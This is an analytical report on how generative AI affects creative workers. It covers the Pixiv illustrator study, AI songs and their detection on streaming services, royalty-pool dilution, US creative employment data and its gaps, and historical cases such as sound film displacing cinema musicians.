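Pixiv is a large Japanese website where artists post anime and manga-style drawings. It isn't mainly a job market, but attention there can lead to commissions and paying fans. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied the site after the launch of a prominent image generator. They looked at the majority of established artists, who did not make AI their main tool.

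Illustrators posted significantly less after the launch, while comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to comics' need for consistency. A comic artist has to draw the same character in the same style from panel to panel, whereas an illustration only has to look good by itself.

The illustrators posted less, and viewers bookmarked fewer of their posts. Many artists on Pixiv draw characters from franchises such as Pokémon, and illustrators whose franchises attracted more AI images cut their uploads more. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a general loss of interest in the site, or in drawing after the pandemic, would not obviously be greater in franchises with more AI images.

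Some artists may have uploaded less because they moved their work elsewhere, for instance to keep it from being used to train AI models, rather than because they drew less. Illustrators more exposed to AI also avoided tags common on AI images and started drawing characters from a wider range of franchises. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to spread risk.

The comic artists and the freelancers on longer projects have a similar advantage, because their readers and clients want many pieces that fit together. The work that disappeared first was short and could stand alone. If music follows the same pattern, composers of 30-second background tracks should lose work before a producer who has to give an album's twelve songs a consistent sound.

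However, that protection depends on the generators' current limits. The Pixiv study covers the launch of one image generator, and later tools may be better at keeping a character consistent. Suno's v6 can already edit single parts of a song, which makes it more useful for longer projects than a generator that has to remake the whole song each time.

### Audio, voice-over and music

The evidence about audio freelancers is thin. None of these studies separately estimates AI's effect on them, mainly because the researchers assumed the first generative tools would hardly affect audio work and included it in the comparison group.

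| Study | How it treats audio work |
|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Audio editing belongs to the "manual-intensive" comparison group |
| Hui and colleagues | Audio editing is outside the group affected by image generators |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Audio and music production has an exposure score of 0, voice work 0.125 |

It was reasonable to assume that generative AI had not affected audio work in 2022 and early 2023, before Udio launched. But a study that relies on this assumption to use audio work as its baseline can't show that audio work is safe.

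UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* says that audio and music production, along with logo and graphic design, "seem safe" for now because Siddiq and Zhang give them exposure scores of 0. Those scores measure the share of an occupation's tasks that a text model such as ChatGPT could do in half the time. They do not cover software that generates songs, clones voices or mixes tracks. A score of 0 can also be misleading for graphic design, since Hui and colleagues and Demirci and colleagues both found that designers lost work after image generators arrived. The score for voice work is equally unhelpful because voice talent was matched to the occupation of actor.

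Chin and colleagues list the 15 kinds of work that gained the most share of Upwork posts between early 2025 and early 2026 and the 15 that lost the most. Neither audio production nor voice work is on either list. If the researchers counted them separately, each lost less than 0.1 percentage points of all posts. That would be less than about a tenth of the share of a category with 1% of posts, but it could be almost half the share of a category with only 0.2%.

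This check also can't detect falling fees. A better check would compare work that song generators can do, such as short background tracks, with work they mostly can't, such as podcast editing, before and after Udio's launch in April 2024.

### Work that the records miss

Clients and freelancers can also leave a site without anyone losing work. A client who finds a good illustrator may pay her directly next time to avoid the fees, which would look like a lost job in the site's records. A writer who leaves Upwork for a staff position would look like a loss there too, though she would appear as employed in payroll data. Such moves have always happened, so they can explain the results only if they became more common among exposed freelancers just after the AI launches. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research which found that few freelancers use several sites and that clients don't easily switch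 between hiring online and offline.

Most music work probably never reaches these sites. Bands often find a mixing engineer through another band or a studio, so people who advertise for one on Upwork may care more about price than most clients do and be more willing to try software.

The end of the pandemic may also have caused the falls. Many businesses moved online in 2020 and 2021, and some of the resulting demand for websites and blog posts was bound to fade. The comparison groups don't correct for a slump that mostly affects writers. Teutloff and colleagues tested for this by pretending that ChatGPT had come out in May 2022, and found no effect at that date. Exposed and unexposed work had also followed similar trends until the real launch. It therefore seems unlikely that a separate slump for writers began in the same weeks.

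Other causes are harder to rule out for image work, because image generators arrived closer to the end of the pandemic boom. The Decoder points out that the games industry, which employs many artists, was also in crisis at the time.

AI has also created new or previously rare kinds of freelance work. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled relative to unaffected work. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related posts more often combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together, such as generating a video with AI, editing it and adding motion graphics. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related posts were 52% higher than for other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but AI-related hourly contracts involved 41% more hours, so the larger budgets probably reflect bigger projects more than better pay.

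Freelancers who lose work can try to move into these new jobs. Manav Raj and colleagues studied how freelancers changed the way they compete after ChatGPT's launch, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Chin and colleagues report that the research found more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, but that skills specific to their old field could limit where they went. A blogger can learn to edit AI drafts fairly quickly but would need much longer to learn to build a chatbot.

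## AI-generated music on streaming services

Streaming services check uploaded music for AI, so there is much better data on AI songs than on freelance audio work. But the services count uploads and plays, and a producer can lose work to AI without changing either number.

### What people upload and what they play

Fully AI-generated songs made up roughly 10% of daily uploads to Deezer in January 2025, when the service began counting them, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The table shows later figures from Deezer (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer*, iMusician's *33% of Apple Music Uploads, 44% of Deezer Uploads Are AI-Generated* and Deezer (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

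| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | over 28% | about 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unknown |

So far, there is no sign that people are uploading less non-AI music as AI uploads grow. The Next Web's claim that AI made more than half of June's uploads is probably slightly overstated, because AI's average share that month was about 49% if other uploads stayed at 95,000 a day. In October, Deezer gave the same figure of nearly 90,000 AI songs a day in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Growth may have paused, or Deezer may not have updated the number.

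Other services report similar shares of AI-generated music. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reports that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music are fully AI-generated. On the smaller service Tidal, the share was 43% over 90 days in autumn 2026 and more than 60% on November 6, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026).

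Few people play AI-generated songs. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer and less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. On Tidal, 96% of them had no plays in three months (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*).

However, comparing plays with uploads may make AI music look less popular than it is. Most listening goes to songs more than a few months old, so a kind of music that barely existed two years ago would have a small share of streams even if people loved it. Many new songs by human beginners also go unheard. AI tracks make up only 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, a fairer figure to compare with their plays than their 43% share of uploads.

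Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which it says is why they get a low share of streams. iMusician, which distributes artists' music to streaming services, concludes from the figures that listeners respond more strongly to human-made music. That may be true, but the figures can't establish it because Deezer doesn't recommend AI songs to its listeners.

### Detection and its errors

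Music generators leave traces in the sound that people usually can't hear and that rarely occur in real recordings. Deezer's software looks for these traces. Each generator leaves different ones, so the software can also identify which generator made a song. By Deezer's own figures, the software misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. Deezer receives 95,000 tracks a day that aren't AI-generated, so it would wrongly flag fewer than ten of them a day.

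If Deezer mistakes a musician's song for AI-generated music, it stops recommending the song, but Tidal will soon delete it. Tidal plans to start deleting wholly AI-generated tracks on December 9, 2026, and to reject new ones. It uses detection software from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive puts the rate of false alarms below 0.02%, according to Boles. Tidal has tagged about 27 million AI tracks, and if those are 6.3% of the catalogue, it holds around 400 million others. If Tidal has checked them all, a rate of 0.02% would mean 80,000 human recordings deleted by mistake. The real number may be far lower. Boles found no report of an appeals process for the musicians affected.

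Both error rates come from companies that sell detection software, and new music generators could raise them. Deezer can extend its software to detect a new generator's music once it has examples, and is trying to make detection work without them.

Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that songs only partly made with AI remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). A song with a generated string part under a real vocal probably won't appear in any of these counts, even though a string player may have lost a session. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that Apple now requires record labels and distributors to declare when AI made "a material portion" of a song, and plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label. For partly AI-made songs, the accuracy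 of that label will depend heavily on those companies' honesty.

### Fake listeners

Many of the plays that AI songs get are fake. A fraudster can use AI to make thousands of songs at almost no cost, upload them, and collect royalties by having software play each one a modest number of times, so that no single song attracts attention.

Deezer found that up to 85% of streams on AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If that still holds, real people playing AI songs account for about 0.15–0.45% of streams on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure.

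The same numbers suggest that AI songs are not behind most streaming fraud. Fraudulent plays of AI songs would be roughly 0.9–2.6% of all streams, or between a tenth and a third of the 8%. (This combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a share of streams from 2026, so it is only a rough estimate.)

Spotify's figures are harder to interpret. The company has removed 75 million tracks and excludes another 50 million from its recommendations. Giella describes the 75 million as AI tracks, but *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (Paul, 2026) reports that Spotify called them "slop or spam". Spotify's examples of spam tactics include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people were uploading long before Suno existed.

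### The royalty pool

AI songs can cost human artists money even if people play as much human music as before. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a shared pool, and an artist with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the money. In February 2026, artists' rights groups complained in an open letter called "Say No To Suno" that AI songs dilute the pool, according to Michigan Public.

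Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 100 million streams in a month. AI songs get 2 million of those streams, and the service excludes 85% of the 2 million as fraud. It then divides the money among the remaining 98.3 million streams, of which 98 million belong to human artists. The human artists receive about $996,900 and lose 0.3% of the pool to AI songs.

In general, if AI songs draw a share *a* of all streams and the service excludes a fraction *x* of those, human artists lose

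a(1 − x) / (1 − ax)

of the pool.

| AI share of streams | AI streams excluded | Human artists' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 85% | 0.3% |
| 2% | None | 2% |
| 20% | 85% | 3.6% |
| 20% | None | 20% |

The loss is currently small. If AI songs reached 20% of streams, the loss would probably be closer to 20% than to 3.6%, because much of the growth would have to come from real listeners. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify pays its standard royalties when real listeners play these songs. Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated songs in June, which reduces the loss there to almost nothing as long as its detection works.

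The calculation assumes a fixed pool of money. The pool would grow if AI songs attracted new subscribers, but so few people play them that this seems unlikely to matter yet.

### Lost attention

Some artists can lose much more than the average. If people play AI songs in addition to their usual music, each stream of human-made music earns slightly less and all artists share the loss. But if people play AI songs instead of a particular kind of music, the artists who make that music bear the whole loss.

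If piano music for studying gets 1% of a service's streams and AI takes half of those plays, human artists together lose only 0.5% of the royalty pool. But the whole loss falls on the pianists, who lose half their streaming income. People who are studying probably care less about who is playing than fans of a particular singer do, so these losses seem likely to reach background music first.

Some uploaders compete for attention by passing off AI songs as someone else's work. Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names. According to Michigan Public, the singer SZA complained to the magazine i-D that AI covers of Olivia Dean's music were appearing just after Dean released it.

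Many people also have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one AI song, while 74% of the streaming users in Deezer's survey thought they had none. But the 57% includes people with only one AI song. If everyone had 1,000 songs in their playlists, and each song had the same small chance of being AI-generated, fewer than one AI song in every 1,000 would be enough for 57% of people to have at least one. The finding is consistent with most people being unable to recognise AI music, but it doesn't show that they listen to much of it.

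A few AI acts have real audiences. Xania Monet, a fictional R&B singer, has reached the Billboard charts and reportedly has a record deal worth millions of dollars. The poet Telisha Jones writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs. For music producers, one act like this may be more worrying than 90,000 unplayed uploads a day, because Suno does work for which Jones would otherwise have needed a producer and musicians.

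Such success may become harder to repeat. Spotify now labels an artist profile an "AI Persona" if it doesn't represent a real person. It leaves these profiles out of its recommendations by default, but can still recommend them to listeners who follow them.

### Background, advertising and library music

Music for advertisements, company videos and podcasts could be where AI takes the most paid work, and this loss would not appear in streaming counts. A client who needs such music can commission a composer or license a track from a music library. A client who generates the music instead has no reason to upload it to Deezer.

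Suppose a composer usually earns $1,000 for a 30-second track in a bank's advertisement. At $0.004 per stream, she would need 250,000 plays to earn the same amount. If the bank's advertising agency generates the track with Suno instead, she loses the whole fee, but her streams and her share of the royalty pool don't change. Composers of such tracks often play, record and mix everything themselves, so one lost commission can also mean lost production and engineering work.

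Losses seem likely here because such tracks are short and self-contained, like the freelance work that disappeared first, and few people wonder who wrote the music in an advertisement.

On the other hand, a library sells legal certainty along with the music, and an agency may not want to risk a client's campaign on a song from a company that Universal and Sony are suing. Licensed generators could remove this advantage if their terms let customers use the songs elsewhere.

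We found no figures from music libraries on lost licences or commissions, and CISAC's forecast of lost revenue can't replace them, so the size of the loss is unknown. Libraries could help by publishing the number of licences they sell, the average price, and the number of new tracks they buy from composers. Purchases of new tracks might fall first, since a library can keep licensing old recordings long after it stops ordering new ones.

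### What the label deals pay

Under Warner's and Universal's licensing agreements with Suno and Udio, artists and songwriters would receive money if they agree to let the AI use their voice, likeness or style, according to Michigan Public. We found no published amounts and no mention of payments to engineers or session musicians.

A music producer who gets a share of a song's royalties might also get some of the licensing money, depending on her contract. A mixing engineer who charged a flat $500 probably won't, even if the generator was trained on his mix. Singers are also better placed than engineers to be paid for letting others use their style, because fans can recognise a famous voice but will rarely ask for a song that sounds like a particular engineer's mix.

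Spotify is planning another source of licensing income, a tool for making AI covers and remixes. It could launch in early 2027 for an extra $4–5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). A million subscribers at $4.50 would bring in $54 million a year before Spotify took its share. Artists sometimes pay producers to remix their songs, so the tool might earn singers some royalties but reduce paid remix work for producers. However, most fans who use it would never have hired anyone to make a remix.

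### How little most musicians earn

For most musicians, a loss of 0.3% of the royalty pool is too small to notice. *Musicians at Work in the Platform and AI Era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026) surveyed about 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea and found that 77% earned less than €10,000 a year from music. Even a musician who earned €10,000 entirely from streaming would lose only €30 a year if royalties fell by 0.3%, compared with €2,000 if they fell by 20%.

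The 77% figure doesn't measure poverty, because €10,000 buys much more in Nigeria than in the Netherlands and some of the musicians presumably have other jobs. It doesn't measure damage from AI either. Most of the musicians (83%) were dissatisfied with their streaming royalties, but AI songs currently take too little of the royalty pool to explain their dissatisfaction.

Competing for attention may hurt musicians more than dilution does. De Rijk and Prey found that 69% of the musicians they studied spent more time promoting their music online than a few years earlier, and 23% spent over half their working time on tasks such as social media, tour planning and messages to fans. Competition from other humans probably explains most of this so far, but tens of thousands of extra AI-generated songs a day may make it harder to get noticed.

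Many engineers work for musicians with incomes like these. A singer who earns €3,000 a year from music has to think hard before spending $500 on a mix, whether or not AI songs take any of her streams. She is much more likely to stop hiring an engineer because an automatic mix is cheap than because her royalties have fallen by a few euros.

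## Employment and pay in creative occupations

Employment statistics for people on a payroll show heavy losses of creative jobs in the United States since 2022. It is much harder to tell how many of those losses AI caused.

### The loss of 200,000 jobs

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) estimates that US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. Film and television lost over 100,000, almost a third of their jobs, and publishing lost over 70,000. Media employment had previously fallen this far for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but this time there is no general recession.

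Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is which industries are shrinking. Every branch of digital media is losing jobs, while in-person entertainment is growing. A weak economy would probably hurt both, since people can easily give up concert tickets. If AI were taking the work, we would expect this split, because AI can produce an image or a soundtrack but can't perform on stage.

But several other causes would produce the same split. Studios spent heavily on new series while competing for streaming subscribers, then cut back. Some production has moved to cheaper countries. Media companies have merged, and a merged company needs only one marketing department. Audiences have also moved from films and television to social media creators, many of whom edit their own videos. None of these changes takes work from live entertainment, so its growth is not evidence that AI, rather than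 these changes, caused the split. Part of that growth may also be a late recovery from the pandemic.

The timing suggests AI didn't cause most of the early losses. Creative industries lost roughly 50,000 jobs in the last year, about the same as the annual average for all four years, although the pace has picked up in recent months. AI improved greatly over that period, so if it had been the main cause all along, the losses should have grown much more. Film was already shedding jobs in 2023, when video generators could make only short, obviously flawed clips. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. AI could still explain a larger share of the recent losses, especially in graphic design, where employment had been fairly stable before.

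Companies could settle some of this by disclosing which jobs they have automated, but Politano points out that they have good reasons not to. Audiences might object, and admitting to using AI may weaken a company's copyright in the work.

The figures are a poor guide to recording studios because they group sound recording with film, and film and television account for nearly all of that sector's job losses. But some sound engineers will have lost work along with the film crews. Film and sound recording companies employ 14% of broadcast, sound and video technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Broadcast, Sound, and Video Technicians*.

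Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, found a similar split in a different set of government records. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting fell by an average of 6.0%, while it rose by 3.9% in other industries. The two groups had followed parallel trends until then, even through the pandemic. Newspapers had long been in decline, but "publishing" in these records includes software companies, whose growth could have hidden that decline in the earlier figures.

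The study doesn't claim that AI caused the split, but it found that fewer 22- to 24-year-olds worked in the three industries in cities and quarters with more job advertisements asking for AI skills. This relationship became stronger after late 2022. Mid-career workers did better. However, the advertisements came from the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications and data companies, so an internet company's advertisement for an AI specialist in Los Angeles may have nothing to do with a young film editor there losing her job.

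### Artists' earnings and hours

Studies of occupations are more useful here than studies of industries, which also count non-creative workers such as a film studio's accountants. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations that were more exposed to AI with those that were less exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release. It uses a government survey of employers and the American Community Survey of households, both from 2017 to 2024, and later appeared in the Journal of Cultural Economics.

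The scores measure exposure to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

Like the scores in the freelance studies, these are limited because they only measure exposure to software that writes text. Voice cloning can replace some voice actors, for example, but actors are scored as barely exposed. Any work they lost to it would make the damage to more exposed artists look smaller by comparison.

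Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall relative to the others. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. Employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis, but not in others.

The clearest change was in working hours, which rose in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. If artists work longer for the same income, they earn less per hour. A composer who earns $60,000 for 1,800 hours makes about $33 an hour. If she needs 2,000 hours for the same income, she makes $30 an hour, a 10% cut in hourly pay that doesn't appear in her annual income.

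Work that returned after the pandemic seems a likelier explanation than AI for the start of the rise in artists' hours. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can't have affected hours for most of that year. AI may have helped to keep hours high afterwards.

Steady average earnings can also hide displacement. An illustrator who loses all her clients and takes a job in a shop is counted as a shop worker, so her low income no longer counts towards the illustrators' average. If the lowest-earning artists leave first, the occupation's average rises. Such departures should eventually appear as lower employment, but the study's employment results are its least certain.

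The study also used Gallup's surveys of workers, in which about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were also more likely to use it for ideas and small tasks. These findings are consistent with a shift in roles, but the surveys, like the studio interviews, covered people who still have work.

The data end in 2024, and Makridis cautions that they capture only the early days of generative AI, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). Udio didn't launch until 2024. Since then, Suno has released several better models, and AI's success rate on commissioned freelance projects has risen sharply. The study is therefore decent evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly cut artists' earnings, but weak evidence about their earnings today.

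### Young software developers

The best-known evidence that AI is shutting out beginners comes from software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By September 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had continued to grow.

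Pay changed little, so most of the adjustment was in the number of jobs. This is similar to the invented city, where almost all the mixing engineers kept their work but few newcomers could start. A count of all developers could easily have failed to show this pattern.

One possible explanation is that AI can replace book learning more easily than tacit knowledge, which new graduates have had little time to acquire. The same could be true in a studio. An audio course can teach a student what a compressor does, but not how to tell that a nervous singer needs a break. Another is that companies find it much easier not to hire someone than to dismiss an employee.

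Some economists attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to the wider economy rather than to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Wang and colleagues cite research that reaches the same conclusion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested part of this objection by comparing workers at the same company in the same month. If a company cuts back because borrowing has become expensive, it should cut less exposed jobs too. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by about 15% relative to the least exposed fifth, and there was still a fall when they excluded technology companies. But the comparison can't rule out that companies had hired too many young people for the exposed jobs in particular.

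Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI's effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%, and an updated version of the Danish research found hardly any effect on beginners' earnings or hours. The difference from the United States is hard to explain, because Danish companies can buy the same AI tools as American ones. They may use them differently, or Danish employment practices may slow the adjustment, but the contrast makes it less likely that adopting AI always leads to a decline like the American one.

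The evidence on developers is stronger than the evidence on young mixing engineers. The ADP analysis covers only full-time employees, and many young engineers start with a few paid mixes alongside another job, so it would not have included them.

### Official figures for sound engineers, musicians, designers and writers

The government publishes figures for individual creative occupations. The table's figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and from pages that republish official data: Wagedex's *Sound Engineering Technicians Salary* and *Musicians and Singers Pay*, and My Future's *Graphic Designers*. The row for artists is from the Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists*.

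| Occupation | Median pay | Projected change in jobs over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sound engineering technicians | $73,130 a year (2025) | −2% |
| Musicians and singers | $47.80 an hour (2025) | +0.3% |
| Graphic designers | $61,300 a year (undated) | Little or none |
| Writers and authors | $76,910 a year (2025) | Little or none for media and communication jobs as a whole |
| Craft and fine artists | $55,290 a year (2025) | −1% |

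Between May 2024 and May 2025, median pay rose by 10.1% for sound engineering technicians and by about 13% for musicians with payroll jobs, compared with 3% for all US occupations. On these figures alone, AI doesn't seem to be hurting engineers.

However, median pay can also rise when the lowest-paid people lose their jobs. Suppose a studio's five technicians earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, so the median is $60,000. If the studio lets go of the youngest, who earns $40,000, the median rises to $65,000 although nobody has had a raise. There is no evidence that this explains the 10.1%, which may reflect real raises or chance, but a higher median is compatible with fewer openings for beginners.

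Employment is projected to change very gradually. The projected 2% decline in sound engineering technician jobs means 300 fewer jobs by 2034, or 30 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says AI is one of the technologies that will let fewer technicians set up and run equipment. In its August 2026 projections, it wrote that generative AI "may limit demand" for some jobs in the arts, design and media, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

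Forecasts like these are not evidence that AI's effects will be small. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* projected that writers' jobs would grow by 4% between 2022 and 2032, and ChatGPT came into wide use early in that period.

### People who are missing from the payroll

Employers reported 36,180 payroll jobs for musicians and singers in May 2025, but the official projections start from 170,400. Wagedex attributes the difference to the self-employed, whom the employer survey doesn't cover.

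Self-employment explains only part of the gap between total employment and the employer survey's count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* puts the self-employed at 47% of the occupation, or about 80,000 people, which leaves roughly 54,000 unaccounted for. Most of them probably play in churches. Religious and similar organisations account for 35% of musicians' jobs, or almost 60,000, but the employer survey records only 7,640 jobs in religious organisations.

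Payroll data cover about a fifth of musicians' jobs, and those jobs are not typical. More than half are with performing arts companies, such as orchestras, which song generators threaten much less than they threaten session guitarists. If AI took a quarter of session guitarists' work, the payroll figures might not change.

The main studies have similar gaps:

| Records | Study | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
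| Census Bureau employment records | Palmedo and colleagues | The self-employed, contractors, and employees who worked for only part of a quarter |
| ADP payroll records | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The self-employed, part-time employees, and staff of companies that don't use ADP |
| Government survey of employers | Makridis | The self-employed |
| American Community Survey | Makridis | Covers the self-employed, but with few people in each small occupation |

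Counting only people who worked for a whole quarter matters a lot in film, where a sound mixer may join a production for six weeks and then look for the next one. The count excludes her, so it would not change if she lost half her productions.

Payroll data can also exaggerate the loss of creative work when employers replace staff with freelancers. If a studio dismisses an editor and hires her back as a freelancer for the same work, a job disappears from its payroll although the work continues. The editor could still be worse off, since she might lose her health insurance and paid holidays.

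Makridis prefers the American Community Survey to payroll data for artists because many of them are freelancers. The survey also records earnings and hours, which helps because a count that includes freelancers doesn't show how much work each of them has.

### Effects too small for the sample

Household surveys have a different problem because they reach few people in any particular creative job. The government's Current Population Survey has included 44,000 to 51,000 employed people each month since 2021, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Roughly one in 9,500 US workers is a sound engineering technician (16,900 of about 160 million), so a typical month's survey would include about five.

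Five people are too few to show a trend, because a single retirement would look like a 20% fall in employment. The ADP records cover 250,000 to 350,000 workers a month in the 22–25 age group alone, so they can show a decline among young developers that the monthly survey would probably miss.

The American Community Survey is much larger, but it is still imprecise. Data USA's *Writers & authors* estimates that the country had 183,000 writers in 2024, 3.25% more than the year before, with a margin of error of 7.92 percentage points. The true change could easily have been anything from a fall of 5% to a rise of 11%, so the estimate is compatible with AI having eliminated one writing job in 25 that year.

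The same survey is far less precise for sound engineering technicians. There are about 11 times as many writers, and margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of people surveyed, so the margin for technicians would be around 26 percentage points. A fifth of them could lose their jobs in one year without the survey reliably showing it.

A finding of "no significant effect" means that the result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a fairly large one. Suppose a study estimates that earnings rose by 1% for artists exposed to AI, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. A journalist could report that AI hasn't hurt artists, although the estimate allows for a fall of 7%. Makridis found that artists who adopted AI earned slightly more, but told the W. P. Carey School of Business that "the standard errors were high" and called the findings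 only "somewhat positive".

Researchers can combine several years of surveys or several occupations to get larger samples. But an average over 2022 to 2024 mixes months before and after ChatGPT's release, and in a category that combines sound engineers with television technicians, growth in one group can hide a loss in the other.

Tax records could avoid much of this trade-off, because self-employed people have to report their income whether or not they appear on a payroll. US tax forms also ask what kind of business they run. With access to anonymized returns, researchers could follow the same recording engineers and illustrators from 2019 onwards and see who earned less, who left the trade and how many newcomers replaced them. They still wouldn't know why a particular client stopped hiring someone, but they could measure the lost income.

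## Earlier music technologies and the jobs they changed

Generative AI is too new for us to know its long-term effects on engineers' careers, but several earlier music technologies are old enough for us to see how they turned out. Optimists often cite them as proof that new tools change musicians' roles without eliminating them. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* concedes that technology has replaced players in parts of the music business, but argues that it has also made the business bigger and let many more people make music. The business could have grown in this way even if the players who lost work never got it back.

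### Cinema musicians

Silent films created jobs for musicians because they needed live accompaniment. Films increased the number of musicians working in US theatres tenfold, to 22,000 by 1926, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953). Theatre musicians had the steadiest jobs in the trade and made up almost a fifth of their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM).

In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced New York audiences to the Vitaphone, which played a record in time with the film. An orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week each cost a cinema $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost $15,000 at most. A cinema that replaced its orchestra could therefore recover the cost of the equipment in about 17 weeks, excluding running costs.

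Union contracts delayed the dismissals caused by sound film. In 1929 theatres still employed more than 19,000 musicians, having cut less than 14% of the jobs in three years. A year later fewer than 14,000 musicians were left, and the number then settled at around 5,000. By 1950 most of the remaining musicians played for stage shows. Only 18 were organists, although cinemas had once struggled to find enough of them.

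Estimates from the time disagreed. In late 1929 the trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) reported that 5,000 musicians had lost their jobs, while the union's president, Joseph Weber, told Time that 10,000 were out of work. Leiter's figures imply a loss of about 3,000 theatre jobs by then.

Some union branches wanted members to stop recording music for films. Weber thought nobody could block the technology for long, and feared that the studios would hire the best players away from the union. He appealed to the public instead, with advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. One showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog. Members paid for the campaign through a 2% levy, according to the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM.

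More than three million people sent in coupons opposing the removal of live music from theatres. Five of the six people a New York newspaper asked wanted the orchestras back. But signing a coupon was free, and audiences kept buying tickets. According to a report from the period, cited in *The Birth of the Talkies*, cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928. Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the dismissal of musicians a little.

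Cinema owners and film studios gained the most. A few musicians also did very well, because sound films created about 200 studio jobs at $500 a week. If all 200 worked every week, they earned $100,000 a week between them, about a tenth of what theatres paid musicians in 1929. Hundreds of unemployed players travelled to Los Angeles hoping for one of these jobs, but almost all went home without one, often using borrowed money.

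The Depression began in the same years, so sound film wasn't the only reason musicians were out of work. According to Izod's *Screen Tests*, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound equipment in September 1929, and 70 Scottish musicians were unemployed. A year later, only 27 cinemas still lacked the equipment, and 480 to 500 musicians were out of work. The slump could explain part of that rise, but not why American cinemas never rehired their orchestras when the economy recovered, even after union members picketed them and 200 staged a sit-in at a New York theatre.

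### The recording ban of 1942–44

For the first few decades, records probably created more work for musicians than they took away, because people who owned a phonograph became more interested in music. That changed in the 1930s, when radio stations began to rely on records and cafés installed jukeboxes. James Petrillo, who succeeded Weber as the union's president, pointed out that musicians, unlike most workers who lose their jobs to machines, were making the records that replaced them. Session players whose recordings were used to train music generators could make the same complaint.

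The union first tried quotas. In the late 1930s, the radio networks and their affiliated stations agreed to raise their yearly spending on staff musicians from $3.5 million to $5.5 million. But the Department of Justice considered the agreements illegal, and they lapsed in 1940. The number of staff musicians then fell, although the number of stations grew.

On August 1, 1942, the union's members stopped making records. The companies had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway, so they were in no hurry to settle. In a Gallup poll, 73% of respondents wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo over the ban. Decca gave in after 13 months, while Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, when they were in danger of losing artists to Decca.

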